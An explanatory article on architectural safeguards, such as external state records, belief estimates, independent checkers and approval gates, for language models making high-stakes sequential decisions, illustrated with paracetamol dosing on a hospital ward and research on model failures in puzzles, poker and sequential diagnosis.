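# Architectural safeguards for language models used in high-stakes sequential decisions

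## What a sequential decision asks of a language model

An architectural safeguard for a language model is a protection built into the system around the model, and it works regardless of what text the model produces. Designers need such safeguards most when they give a model a sequential decision, which is a series of choices where each choice changes the situation for the next. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and developers now connect these programs to tools that change records, move money or order treatment. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, name clinical triage, financial operations and logistics as areas of growing use, and point out that in all three, part of the situation is hidden and failure has serious consequences. The safeguards include ordinary software that keeps a record of the situation; an explicit choice between acting,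 asking and waiting; planning programs that search for good actions; separate checks on each action; and limits on irreversible actions.

### A patient who needs paracetamol

Suppose a hospital ward lets a language model schedule paracetamol for one adult patient. Each dose is 1,000 mg, with at least four hours between doses and at most 4,000 mg in any 24 hours. *Paracetamol for adults*, the NHS's public advice, gives the same limits, but this example is an illustration and not clinical advice. The 24-hour limit is needed as well as the gap because doses exactly four hours apart would come to six a day, or 6,000 mg.

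The patient arrived in the emergency department in the morning and moved to the ward at noon. The ward chart shows doses at 13:00, 17:00 and 21:00. It is now 01:00, and the patient is in pain. By the chart, one more dose would bring the total to exactly 4,000 mg, which the rules allow. But the emergency department may have given an unrecorded 1,000 mg at 09:00. If it did, the 01:00 dose would be the fifth in sixteen hours and would bring the total to 5,000 mg.

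Overdoses of this size occur in hospitals. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) examined a year of records from a Swiss hospital. Of 13,196 adults who received paracetamol, 2,292 (17.4%) had more than 4,000 mg on at least one calendar day, and most of these had exactly 5,000 mg. The usual cause was a switch from intravenous to oral doses without regard to the time of the last dose. The study excluded patients in the emergency department and intensive care because those units used different prescribing software. In England, most acute hospital trusts have electronic medicines records "in at least part of their organisations", according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), a report by HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety. A dose can easily be missing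 from the records in a ward's software.

A complete chart would not be enough either. *Paula Doreen*, a coroner's report by Field, gives the outcome of an inquest into the death of a 55-year-old woman at a London hospital in January 2022. On three or four occasions, staff had given her paracetamol together with co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol. Both prescriptions were on the system. *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports the coroner's finding that two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist missed the overlap. So missing facts and recorded facts that nobody uses are separate problems for any decision-maker on the ward, human or machine.

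The *state* is the set of facts that matter for what happens next, whether or not anyone can see them. In this example, it includes the time and amount of every dose in the last 24 hours and the patient's weight, liver condition and pain. An *observation* is what the decision-maker sees of the state, such as the chart. Because the chart doesn't show the whole state, the model decides under *imperfect information*.

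A *belief* is a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. If one in five patients from this emergency department has had a dose that is missing from the chart, the belief at 01:00 is 20% that the patient had a dose at 09:00 and 80% that they did not. The term refers to this calculation, not to a mental state of the model. A *policy* is a rule that maps the available information to an action. When a language model chooses the action directly, the model is the policy.

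An *irreversible action*, such as swallowing a tablet, is one whose effects nobody can undo in the time available without unacceptable harm or expense. The NHS advises that one extra dose of paracetamol is unlikely to cause problems, although too much can damage the liver. The danger in the example therefore comes mainly from repeating the error, or from giving an extra dose to a patient with a low body weight or a weak liver.

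### The same problem in symbols

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) took the idea from operations research and applied it to problems such as guiding a robot through corridors that look alike. They define a POMDP by six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The last column below shows what a language model on the ward would typically have to work with.

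| Part | Meaning | On the ward | What the model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every possible dose history, weight and liver condition | some facts in text, no list of possibilities |
| A | the possible actions | give 1,000 mg, wait, telephone the emergency department | names and descriptions of tools |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | a dose adds 1,000 mg to the total and probably eases the pain | a loose description; the model must supply the rest |
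| R(s, a) | immediate reward for action a in state s | relief counts in favour, an overdose heavily against | instructions in words, rarely numbers |
| Ω | the possible observations | chart entries, answers on the telephone | one result at a time, as text |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | how often the chart omits a dose | usually nothing; the model must supply it |

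The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of rewards over time, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the state is hidden, the policy must take as its input either the history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ), or a belief that summarises this history.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the work between two components. A state estimator uses the rules of probability to revise the belief after each action and observation, and the policy then chooses an action from the belief. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the policy does not need the history itself. It does need the whole belief, not just the most probable state. At 01:00 the most probable state is that the patient had no earlier dose, and a policy that used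 only this guess would give the tablet. A policy that used the whole belief could weigh a 20% chance of an overdose against the delay of a telephone call. The mathematics treats the call like any other action, one that takes time and yields an observation.

Language models rarely receive the problem in this form. In the experiments of *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the model gets a plain-language description of the domain, the goal, the known facts and the format of each action, but never the formal definition. It gets missing facts only by acting, through a text observation or an error message. Some runs add statistical hints about the hidden facts, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. A ward model would need the same kind of information about unrecorded doses.

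The prompt can rarely include the entire state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) concludes that, for an agent working in a company's digital workspace, the state is generally too large to write out and partly inaccessible to the agent. Systems commonly use text in place of the belief. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), for example, approximates the belief by the task description plus as much recent history as fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This text may contain the evidence for a belief, but the probabilities still have to be computed from it.

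Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *State-Centric Decision Process*. They argue that a POMDP assumes states and transitions already exist, whereas web pages and command lines emit raw text that does not determine what the states are. Which distinctions matter depends on the goal, so two histories that are equivalent for someone writing a summary may differ for someone making a purchase. The objection is strong for a general assistant with open-ended tasks but weaker for the ward, where the goal is fixed in advance and a designer can define the state as doses, times and a few facts about the patient. High-stakes tasks are often this narrow, which makes explicit state more practical for them than for general assistants.

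### The loop that puts a model in charge

Developers usually give a model control through a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. A surrounding program sends the model the task, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a passage of reasoning and names an action. The program carries out the action, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model names the action that ends the task.

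Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A passage of reasoning, which they call a thought, is an action in L. It only lengthens the context from which the model produces its next output, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thoughtₜ). It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

Using ReAct, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM-540B model beat systems trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In a hand-checked sample of failures on a question-answering test, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had difficulty recovering. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the gains to the close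 resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the mixing of reasoning with action. Jeong and colleagues still describe the basic design, in which a neural network operates on raw history, as the dominant approach.

The loop has no separate store for the state, so its only memory is the growing text. Suppose that at 17:00 on the ward the model wrongly writes that the patient has had one dose today, when the chart shows two. That sentence joins the context, and nothing in the loop marks it as less reliable than the chart. The chart entry may meanwhile drop out of the context window. The error then carries forward unless later evidence corrects it, as Kingston and colleagues observe of mistaken updates in card games.

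The loop also has no separate step for deciding, in which the system would list the options and compare them against a belief. The model writes a thought and then names an action. Kingston and colleagues cite a survey of 211 papers on agents in which deciding accounted for 5.1% of the behaviour described and reasoning for 20.2%. A model may well write a careful comparison anyway, but the loop will carry out the action even if the model compared nothing or the action conflicts with its comparison.

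### The arithmetic of compounding error

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the task succeeds only if all n steps do, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and to succeed 99% of the time it needs about 99.99% per step. A ward with 25 patients on four doses a day requires 100 dosing decisions daily, so a scheduler that is right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake on more than three days in five.

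The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. If a model mishandled every decision for 1% of patients and none for the rest, its average accuracy would still be 99% per step, so the average can't be used to distinguish clustered errors from independent ones. In this example, 99% of patients would have no errors, but the other 1% would suffer the same mistake repeatedly, which with paracetamol is much worse than isolated errors.

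The other assumption, that no error can be corrected, matters more for design. Let r be the probability that someone or something corrects an error before it does harm. The effective success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p = 99% and r = 90%, this is 99.9%, so correcting nine errors in ten raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90% without any improvement in the model.

Staff cannot repair an error in an irreversible action once the action has been taken. The morning review is soon enough to fix a wrong entry in a schedule, but too late if the patient has already swallowed the wrong tablet. Any check on an irreversible action therefore has to happen after the model proposes it and before it is executed. The effect on the overall success rate is a reason to concentrate checks on these steps. If the model gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, only 10 steps are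 irreversible, and staff can repair every error in the other 90, the success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, even before any checks on those 10.

### Safeguards, instructions and training

A developer can write the rule "never exceed 4,000 mg in 24 hours" into the prompt, or train the model further on correct schedules. Both remedies act through the model and can make bad proposals less likely. An architectural safeguard changes what happens to a bad proposal after the model makes it.

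*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats an agent's overall policy as a combination of two parts, π_overall = f(π_LLM, π_scaffold), where the scaffold is the software around the model that handles prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls. Architectural safeguards belong to the scaffold, but so does the prompt, and an instruction in a prompt constrains the model only as far as the model follows it. A safeguard is architectural if it would still hold when the model produced the worst possible text. A program that adds up the recorded doses and blocks a fifth one meets this test, unlike an instruction to count carefully.

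In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 5,000 examples of expert play with explanations, then refined it by reinforcement learning with a reward at each step. Its reasoning came to resemble an expert's, but its play remained too inaccurate. Connecting a model to an external solver, a conventional program that computes strong moves, worked much better. Poker suits this approach because its rules are exact and good solvers already exist. In an emergency department, by contrast, no comparable program can calculate how often staff forget to record a dose.

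A safeguard's guarantee also depends on its rules and its data. A program that counts doses will enforce a wrong rule if given one, and it counts only the doses in its record. Cabrera-Diaz and colleagues studied an automatic alert that calculated 24-hour totals and intervals between doses, and they list undocumented doses among the things it could not process. A safeguard for the ward needs to represent the possibility that a dose is missing from the record, as well as the total.

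### One decision, from record to result

At 01:00 a safeguarded version of the ward system would work as follows.

1. **Record.** A program reads the state record, a structured store outside the model's text that only defined operations can change. It holds the doses at 13:00, 17:00 and 21:00, and an open entry: medicines given in the emergency department, unconfirmed.
2. **Belief.** The system attaches a probability to each possibility that the open entry allows, here 20% for a dose at 09:00 and 80% for none.
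3. **Proposal.** The model receives the record and the belief and proposes an action: give 1,000 mg now. It has no means of carrying out the action itself.
4. **Check.** A checker, separate from the model, tests the proposal against fixed rules. The recorded doses plus the new one make 4,000 mg, which passes. A further rule counts any unconfirmed dose as given, which makes 5,000 mg, and the proposal fails.
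5. **Release.** The system holds the dose at an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person or a second system releases it. The nurse on duty telephones the emergency department, learns that the patient did have 1,000 mg at 09:00, and declines to release the dose.
6. **Result.** The program enters the 09:00 dose in the record, closes the open entry and notes that the patient received nothing at 01:00. The patient is still in pain, and the nurse asks the doctor about a different painkiller. The next paracetamol decision starts from a record with four doses in it, the earliest of which leaves the 24-hour window at 09:00.

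## How language models fail when they choose the moves themselves

A model that chooses its own actions must do four things: keep track of known facts as they change, infer the facts it cannot see, choose the action that best fits those inferences, and look far enough ahead to avoid later problems. A failure in any of the four can lead to the same wrong dose, but each needs a different repair. For example, a reliable record of doses helps a model that loses count, but not one that reads the count correctly and then chooses the wrong dose. The table shows how each failure might appear on the ward and a test a builder could run to tell it from the others.

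| Link | Symptom on the ward | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the state | The model counts two doses when the chart shows three | Ask for the 24-hour total after every entry and compare it with a program's total |
| Inferring what is hidden | The patient mentions a tablet at breakfast, and the model's estimate of a missing dose hardly moves | Ask for the probability before and after each new fact and compare the change with Bayes' rule |
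| Turning a belief into an action | The model puts the risk of a missing dose at 20% and acts as if it were zero | Supply the probability and the costs, let a program compute the best action, and compare |
| Looking ahead | Every dose is within the rules, but the patient reaches the limit at 01:00 and can have nothing more until 13:00 | Supply the permitted actions at each step and score the whole night |

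### Tracking the state

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses the 8-puzzle, in which nothing is hidden, to test how well models follow a changing situation. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. Every solvable starting position can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

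Four models received the same 50 random puzzles: OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models could not run code or use any other tool. Each returned a complete list of moves for each puzzle, and a program played the list, stopping at the first illegal move or repeated position.

GPT-5-Thinking had the best first-attempt result, solving 30% of the puzzles. Its prompt contained three worked examples that imitated a search algorithm, scoring each position by how far the tiles were from their places. It solved 22% with ordinary step-by-step examples and about 8% with the rules alone. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone, but solved fewer when given examples. Across all three prompts, Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama solved none.

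Illegal moves were the main cause of Gemini's failures, and one of its transcripts shows how they arise. After seven correct moves, the model slid tile 6 down, but the board it wrote next also showed tile 2 in a new place. The next move was legal on that board but illegal on the real one. The model carried on to the end and declared the puzzle solved. This is the same kind of error as a wrong dose count written at 17:00 that affects everything after it.

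Schepanowski and Ling then allowed up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid board. One condition gave the model only that board. Another also explained why the previous attempt had failed, and the most detailed added the length of the shortest solution. With the search-style prompt and the most detailed feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes, about 75,000 tokens (fragments of words) and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

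Advice does not explain all of this gain. Every retry also gave the model a corrected board computed by a program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the board from the effect of another try. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both reached their best score, 18%, when they received the corrected board with no explanation. With the step-by-step examples, both GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback grew more detailed. These results show that explaining an error to a model does not reliably help the model correct it.

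### Inferring what is hidden

Most high-stakes decisions also depend on facts that no record contains. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied decisions of this kind with three games. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and the model must work out the opponent's habits from past rounds. The second is a small poker game with three players and a 20-card deck. The third is The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in. The main experiments used three models whose internal workings can be inspected (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B).

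The researchers used linear probes to estimate what each model had inferred. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple formula, f(h) = Wh + b, that uses this list to predict something else, such as the opponent's card. To build one, the researchers ran thousands of games in which they knew the hidden facts, recorded h just before the model chose its action, and fitted W and b to predict those facts. They then tested the probe on games they had not used for fitting. They did not change the model or give it the probe's output. For comparison, they asked the model the same question in words.

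The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of the five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the network. Sobotka and colleagues use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between the hidden facts and what the model recovers of them, where "belief" means the estimate that someone can extract from the network.

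The probe could have an advantage because the network computes a good estimate that its answer fails to convey, or because the probe does the inference itself. To test this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the raw facts of the simplest game. It came close to the probe at predicting the opponent's action frequencies, which are little more than a count. It did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, while the probe still did well. So the network must have done the harder part of the calculation.

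In the simplest game, the probe trained on about 2,600 games labelled with the correct answers, whereas the model answered without any such practice, so part of the probe's lead may be calibration it gained from that training. The safer conclusion for builders is that a model's stated probability is weak evidence of what its network has computed. Most builders can't use probes instead, because commercial models don't expose their internal activations.

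Accuracy also fell when an inference needed several steps. When the opponent was one of two types, each with a stated strategy, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The estimates then became less responsive as a game went on. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence o should change the odds between two possibilities z and z′ by a fixed amount:

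log [bₜ(z) / bₜ(z′)] − log [bₜ₋₁(z) / bₜ₋₁(z′)] = log [P(o | z) / P(o | z′)]

Here bₜ is the belief after round t. On the ward, suppose the belief that the patient had the missing 09:00 dose is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The patient then mentions a tablet at breakfast, a remark eight times as likely from someone who had the dose as from someone who did not. The odds become 2 to 1, and the belief rises to 67%. A system that moved the log-odds only half as far as it should would stop at 41%.

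Sobotka and colleagues compared the two sides of this equation across hundreds of games. The correlation for the probed beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the simplest game and by turn 3 of the other two. Llama's updates started at about the right size and later became too small. The prompts were short throughout, so the cause was not text dropping out of the context window. For poker and The Chameleon, the researchers had to take P(o | z) from the models' own probabilities, so those two results measure consistency rather than correctness.

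In round 15, probes recovered the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama most easily and the middle ones least easily. If the same pattern held on a hospital ward, entries in the middle of a long chart would be most at risk.

### Turning a belief into an action

A good estimate is useful only if it changes what the model does. In the simplest game, the best response is the action a with the largest value of Σ b(a′)u(a, a′), where b(a′) is the probability that the opponent plays a′ and u(a, a′) is the model's payoff when it plays a against a′. One prompt in the study gives the model 3.7 points if both players choose A, 9.1 if it plays A against B, 8.5 if it plays B against A, and 4.2 if both choose B. If the opponent plays A 63% of the time, A is worth 0.63 × 3.7 + 0.37 × 9.1 = 5.7 points and B is worth 6.9, so the model should play B.

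Sobotka and colleagues let a program do this calculation with the beliefs read by the probes. The program's choice had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. They call the model's shortfall the belief-action gap. The 95% figure would include games in which the model leaned only slightly towards the worse action, but the overall loss was also large. Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its probed beliefs would have recovered 96.2% of the rest.

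Writing the belief into the prompt did not reliably fix this problem. When the researchers gave each model its own probed belief in words, its choices changed a great deal, but its payoffs were not consistently higher or lower. They tested this in 2,000 trials of each of the two simpler games and 300 trials of The Chameleon.

In a related test, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time when the prompt gave only the payoffs for each type of opponent. It did worse when the prompt also listed the strategies each type might follow, even though those strategies were directly relevant to the choice.

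Stating the belief in the prompt partly corrected Llama's strong bias towards the action labelled "A". Without it, Llama often gave "A" a probability above 0.9 when "A" was the right choice, but was much less decisive when the right choice was "B". Switching the order of the options made no difference, because the preference followed the letter. A builder can check for this bias with little effort by relabelling the actions and running the same cases again.

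The safeguarded ward system gives the model a 20% belief in a missing dose before asking for a proposal. In these results, the same kind of belief led to better play when a program did the arithmetic, but to no consistent gain when the model received it as text. A belief therefore works as a safeguard only if something outside the model uses it, either to compute the action or to reject a proposal that ignores it. However, the 95% figure comes only from games with two actions and a payoff table in the prompt, and a ward has no agreed table of payoffs.

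The researchers also altered the networks' internal beliefs by adding numbers that pushed the estimate towards a chosen value. In the simplest game, this moved the model's play in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the effect was close to chance. Either the network makes poor use of an accurate estimate, or its actions depend on a wider set of internal signals, only some of which the probe detects. Sobotka and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

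Together, these failures make language models lose at poker against strong programs. Dai and colleagues played eight models against conventional algorithms, with 100 games for each pairing. The strongest algorithm, CFR+, approaches an equilibrium strategy, which an opponent in a two-player game cannot exploit in the long run. In Leduc Hold'em, a miniature form of poker, CFR+ beat all eight models, by margins ranging from 8 chips against GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 against Qwen2.5-3B. In the larger game of Limit Texas Hold'em, a neural-network relative of CFR+ also beat all eight, by between 57.5 and 323.5 chips.

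A player can lose 14 chips in a single game of Leduc, so a loss of 8 over 100 games could easily be bad luck. Losing all sixteen pairings is much harder to explain by luck. Some models beat opponents that don't aim at an equilibrium. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, won 60.5 chips in Leduc from DQN, a program trained by reinforcement learning.

To find the cause, Dai and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and identified three flaws. The first was reliance on rules of thumb where the game calls for calculation. The second was factual error: GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand, although it had roughly a 60% chance of winning. The third was action that contradicted the reasoning, as when Qwen2.5-3B concluded that a three and a ten were weak, said that folding was best, and then raised. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 20 passages of reasoning from each player on a scale from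 0 (worst) to 2 (best). These are the scores for Leduc:

| Model | Avoids rules of thumb | Gets facts right | Acts as it reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The samples are small, and GPT-4.1-mini graded its own outputs in one row. But contradiction between action and explanation was the least severe flaw in every row, and the larger models made far fewer factual errors than the smallest. A reviewer who only checks that an action matches its explanation would therefore miss most of the problems. For example, o4-mini usually did what its reasoning recommended but still lost to CFR+.

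This kind of contradiction also differs from the belief-action gap. A model can follow its written reasoning exactly even though neither the reasoning nor the action reflects a better estimate inside the network.

### Looking ahead

The 8-puzzle study included a condition meant to isolate planning. A program listed the legal moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board, for up to 50 moves. Illegal moves were no longer an obstacle, yet no model solved any of the 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini more often reached the move limit, which ended 68% of its runs. It averaged nearly 47 legal moves per puzzle but ended only about six moves closer to the goal, measured by the tiles' distance from their places.

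A list of legal moves covers only the next step, so the model still has to plan. Each position in the puzzle allows two, three or four moves, and the list doesn't show which of them leads towards the goal. Even without immediate reversals, there are tens of thousands of possible sequences of 20 moves. Solving the puzzle often requires moving a tile out of its correct place for a while, so a model that always takes the move that looks best can get stuck.

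The dosing rules have the same limitation. Suppose the emergency department gave nothing and the ward chart is complete. Doses at 13:00, 17:00, 21:00 and 01:00 all comply with both rules, but together they leave the patient without paracetamol for the next 12 hours. Giving the same four doses six hours apart would avoid that gap. A program that only reports whether a dose is allowed now would approve every dose in the worse schedule.

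The 50-move limit was generous for a good player, since about 94% of puzzles need 26 moves or fewer. It was less generous for the models, as GPT-5-Thinking's successful runs in the feedback condition averaged 49 moves. But the limit did not decide that model's result, because all its runs ended in loops.

Asking for one move per call was a greater handicap. The models saw the current board, the legal moves and their previous move, but no earlier boards or notes from earlier calls. A perfect player could choose from the current board alone, but a model that works out a different long plan at each call may undo its own progress. The models had enough information to follow the prompt's instruction not to reverse their previous move. However, the shortest loop without an immediate reversal takes 12 moves in this puzzle, and to avoid such loops, a model without a consistent plan needs a list of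 the boards it has visited. Schepanowski and Ling counted both kinds of loop together, so their figures don't separate failures to follow the instruction from failures due to lack of memory.

The reply also had to be a single number. Reasoning models can work through a problem before they reply, but Llama 3.1 8B couldn't, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its ability to plan. The prompt was close to the rules-only version, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5-Thinking's zero with its 8% on that version than with its 30% with search-style examples. Because the drop from 8% to zero is only about four puzzles, it is good evidence that the list of moves didn't help but only weak evidence that it did harm.

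The experiment is therefore a fair test of a system that calls a model afresh at every step and relies on a plan emerging. It does not show what the same models could do if they had a record of visited boards and carried a plan from one call to the next. A conventional search program solves these puzzles exactly, and Schepanowski and Ling used one to calculate the solution lengths for their hints.

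### Whether newer models still fail

Many of these models are small, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. This matters because Sobotka and colleagues found real improvement when they asked GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their questions in words. The last two could reason in a scratchpad before answering. Their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every test, and they did better on the two-step inference than on the one-step version. They also lost most of the preference for particular letters.

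All three models still followed Bayes' rule less closely as the game went on, although the two reasoning models declined more slowly. The belief-action gap also narrowed but did not disappear. A program acting on GPT-5.4 mini's stated belief did better than the model itself in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% with three. That comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, which did not use a scratchpad, so it does not show how well a reasoning model would do.

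Newer models have many poker results, but most come from contests among the models themselves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament of two-player games, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's rankings. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating among 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which seats ten players at a table. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* described a nine-model event won by OpenAI's o3, in which most models handled the game well but had trouble with bluffing, position and basic mathematics. These rankings compare models with one another, so they don't measure how far the winner is from sound play.

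A fixed, strong opponent gives a better measure. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test any player against a proprietary poker program in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. *PokerSkill* (2026) used it to test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, all on high reasoning settings, for at least 5,000 hands each. A statistical method removed much of the luck from the results. The benchmark's program beats Slumbot, the champion poker program of 2018, by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 41. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

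A secondary table, Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), lists results for models playing with a default prompt. Its unit label is doubtful, but its entry for Slumbot is also 194, so the figures are almost certainly losses on the same scale. The figures are 223 for Claude Opus 4.5, 204 for Opus 4.6, 170 for Opus 4.7 and 132 for GPT-5.5. The best unaided model still loses steadily, but probably less than Slumbot, a former computer champion. The earlier finding that models fall short of every equilibrium-based program is therefore too pessimistic for the models of 2026.

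A chip total cannot show which of the four links failed, but one comparison in the table offers a clue. The rule-based part of PokerSkill also lost 132 when it played without a language model. GPT-5.5 lost 57 when it played with the help of those rules, less than either the model or the rules lost alone.

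## Trials in medicine, crisis simulation and trading

Failures in puzzles and card games matter to a hospital or a ministry only if models fail in similar ways on its work. Researchers have tested models on sequential decisions in medicine, military crises and financial markets, mostly in simulation or on old records. In the one trial below that involved real patients, the model advised clinicians, who made the decisions.

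### Ordering tests before a diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The diagnostician, either a model or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If the file has no result for a test, this model invents one that fits the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

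The diagnostician can't withdraw a diagnosis or recover money spent on tests. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 list. A third model compares the diagnosis with the published answer and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

With a short prompt and no other help, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO is a structure in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests that would separate them, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests, and one looks for errors. After a debate, they agree on the next action. MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy to 81.9% and cut the average cost to $4,735. A version with a budget reached 79.9% for about $2,400, and one that combined several panels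 reached 85.5% for $7,184.

The saving is better established than the gain in accuracy, because only the difference in cost was statistically significant for o3 in the standard version. In cases where the two versions disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone tended to stick to its first impression and order tests that looked reasonable rather than those that would best separate the remaining possibilities. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

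This resembles two failures from the games: updating estimates too little in response to evidence, and choosing actions that make poor use of an estimate. The transcripts aren't enough to tell the two apart, because nobody measured what o3 had inferred at each step.

Twenty-one doctors, working on the 56 most recent cases, were right 19.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,963. The comparison favours the models because the doctors were all generalists who could not search the internet or consult a colleague, and because the journal chooses its cases for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure false alarms.

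All five doctors in MAI-DxO are one model following instructions, so it is not an architectural safeguard in the sense used here. Its benefit depends on how well the model plays the parts. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three other models on 200 cases from medical exam questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses and the average cost of tests. The two studies used different cases and scoring scales, so results can only be compared within a row.

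| Model and cases | Model alone | Model in MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| o3, journal cases (Nori and colleagues) | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 |
| DeepSeek-V3, exam cases (Tan and colleagues) | 67.8%, $1,063 | 75.0%, $2,460 |
| Kimi-k2, exam cases | 66.8%, $1,457 | 64.0%, $2,221 |
| Llama-3.3, exam cases | 65.7%, $1,857 | 50.3%, $3,029 |
| DeepSeek-V3, hospital cases | 56.8%, $737 | 45.0%, $1,497 |
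| Kimi-k2, hospital cases | 54.2%, $1,041 | 45.0%, $957 |
| Llama-3.3, hospital cases | 50.3%, $1,164 | 30.8%, $1,820 |

On the hospital cases, MAI-DxO made all three models less accurate. With Llama-3.3, the share of harmful results rose from 22% to 57%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the complexity of real clinical notes confused the debate. Their results conflict with Microsoft's finding that MAI-DxO improved every sufficiently capable model, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama. However, Tan and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and the Microsoft team had developed MAI-DxO mainly on a different model, GPT-4.1. Language models also played the patients and judged the answers, although the judge's verdicts of success or failure matched those of medical experts in 94.8% of 365 scenarios.

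*CDPR* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the value of debate. A single small model trained specifically for sequential diagnosis beat groups of models that deliberated over each step. The groups also had higher costs, because each round of discussion tended to prompt requests for more confirmatory tests.

GraphDx gives part of the reasoning to an ordinary program. A language model extracts findings from the conversation, the program scores each disease and ranks the possible tests by usefulness and cost, and the model then chooses the next action. GraphDx had success rates of 79% to 83% on the hospital cases. In a separate test on exam cases, giving Llama-3.3 a map of diseases and symptoms raised its success rate from 65.7% to 77.5%, and adding the program's scores and rankings raised it to 88.3%.

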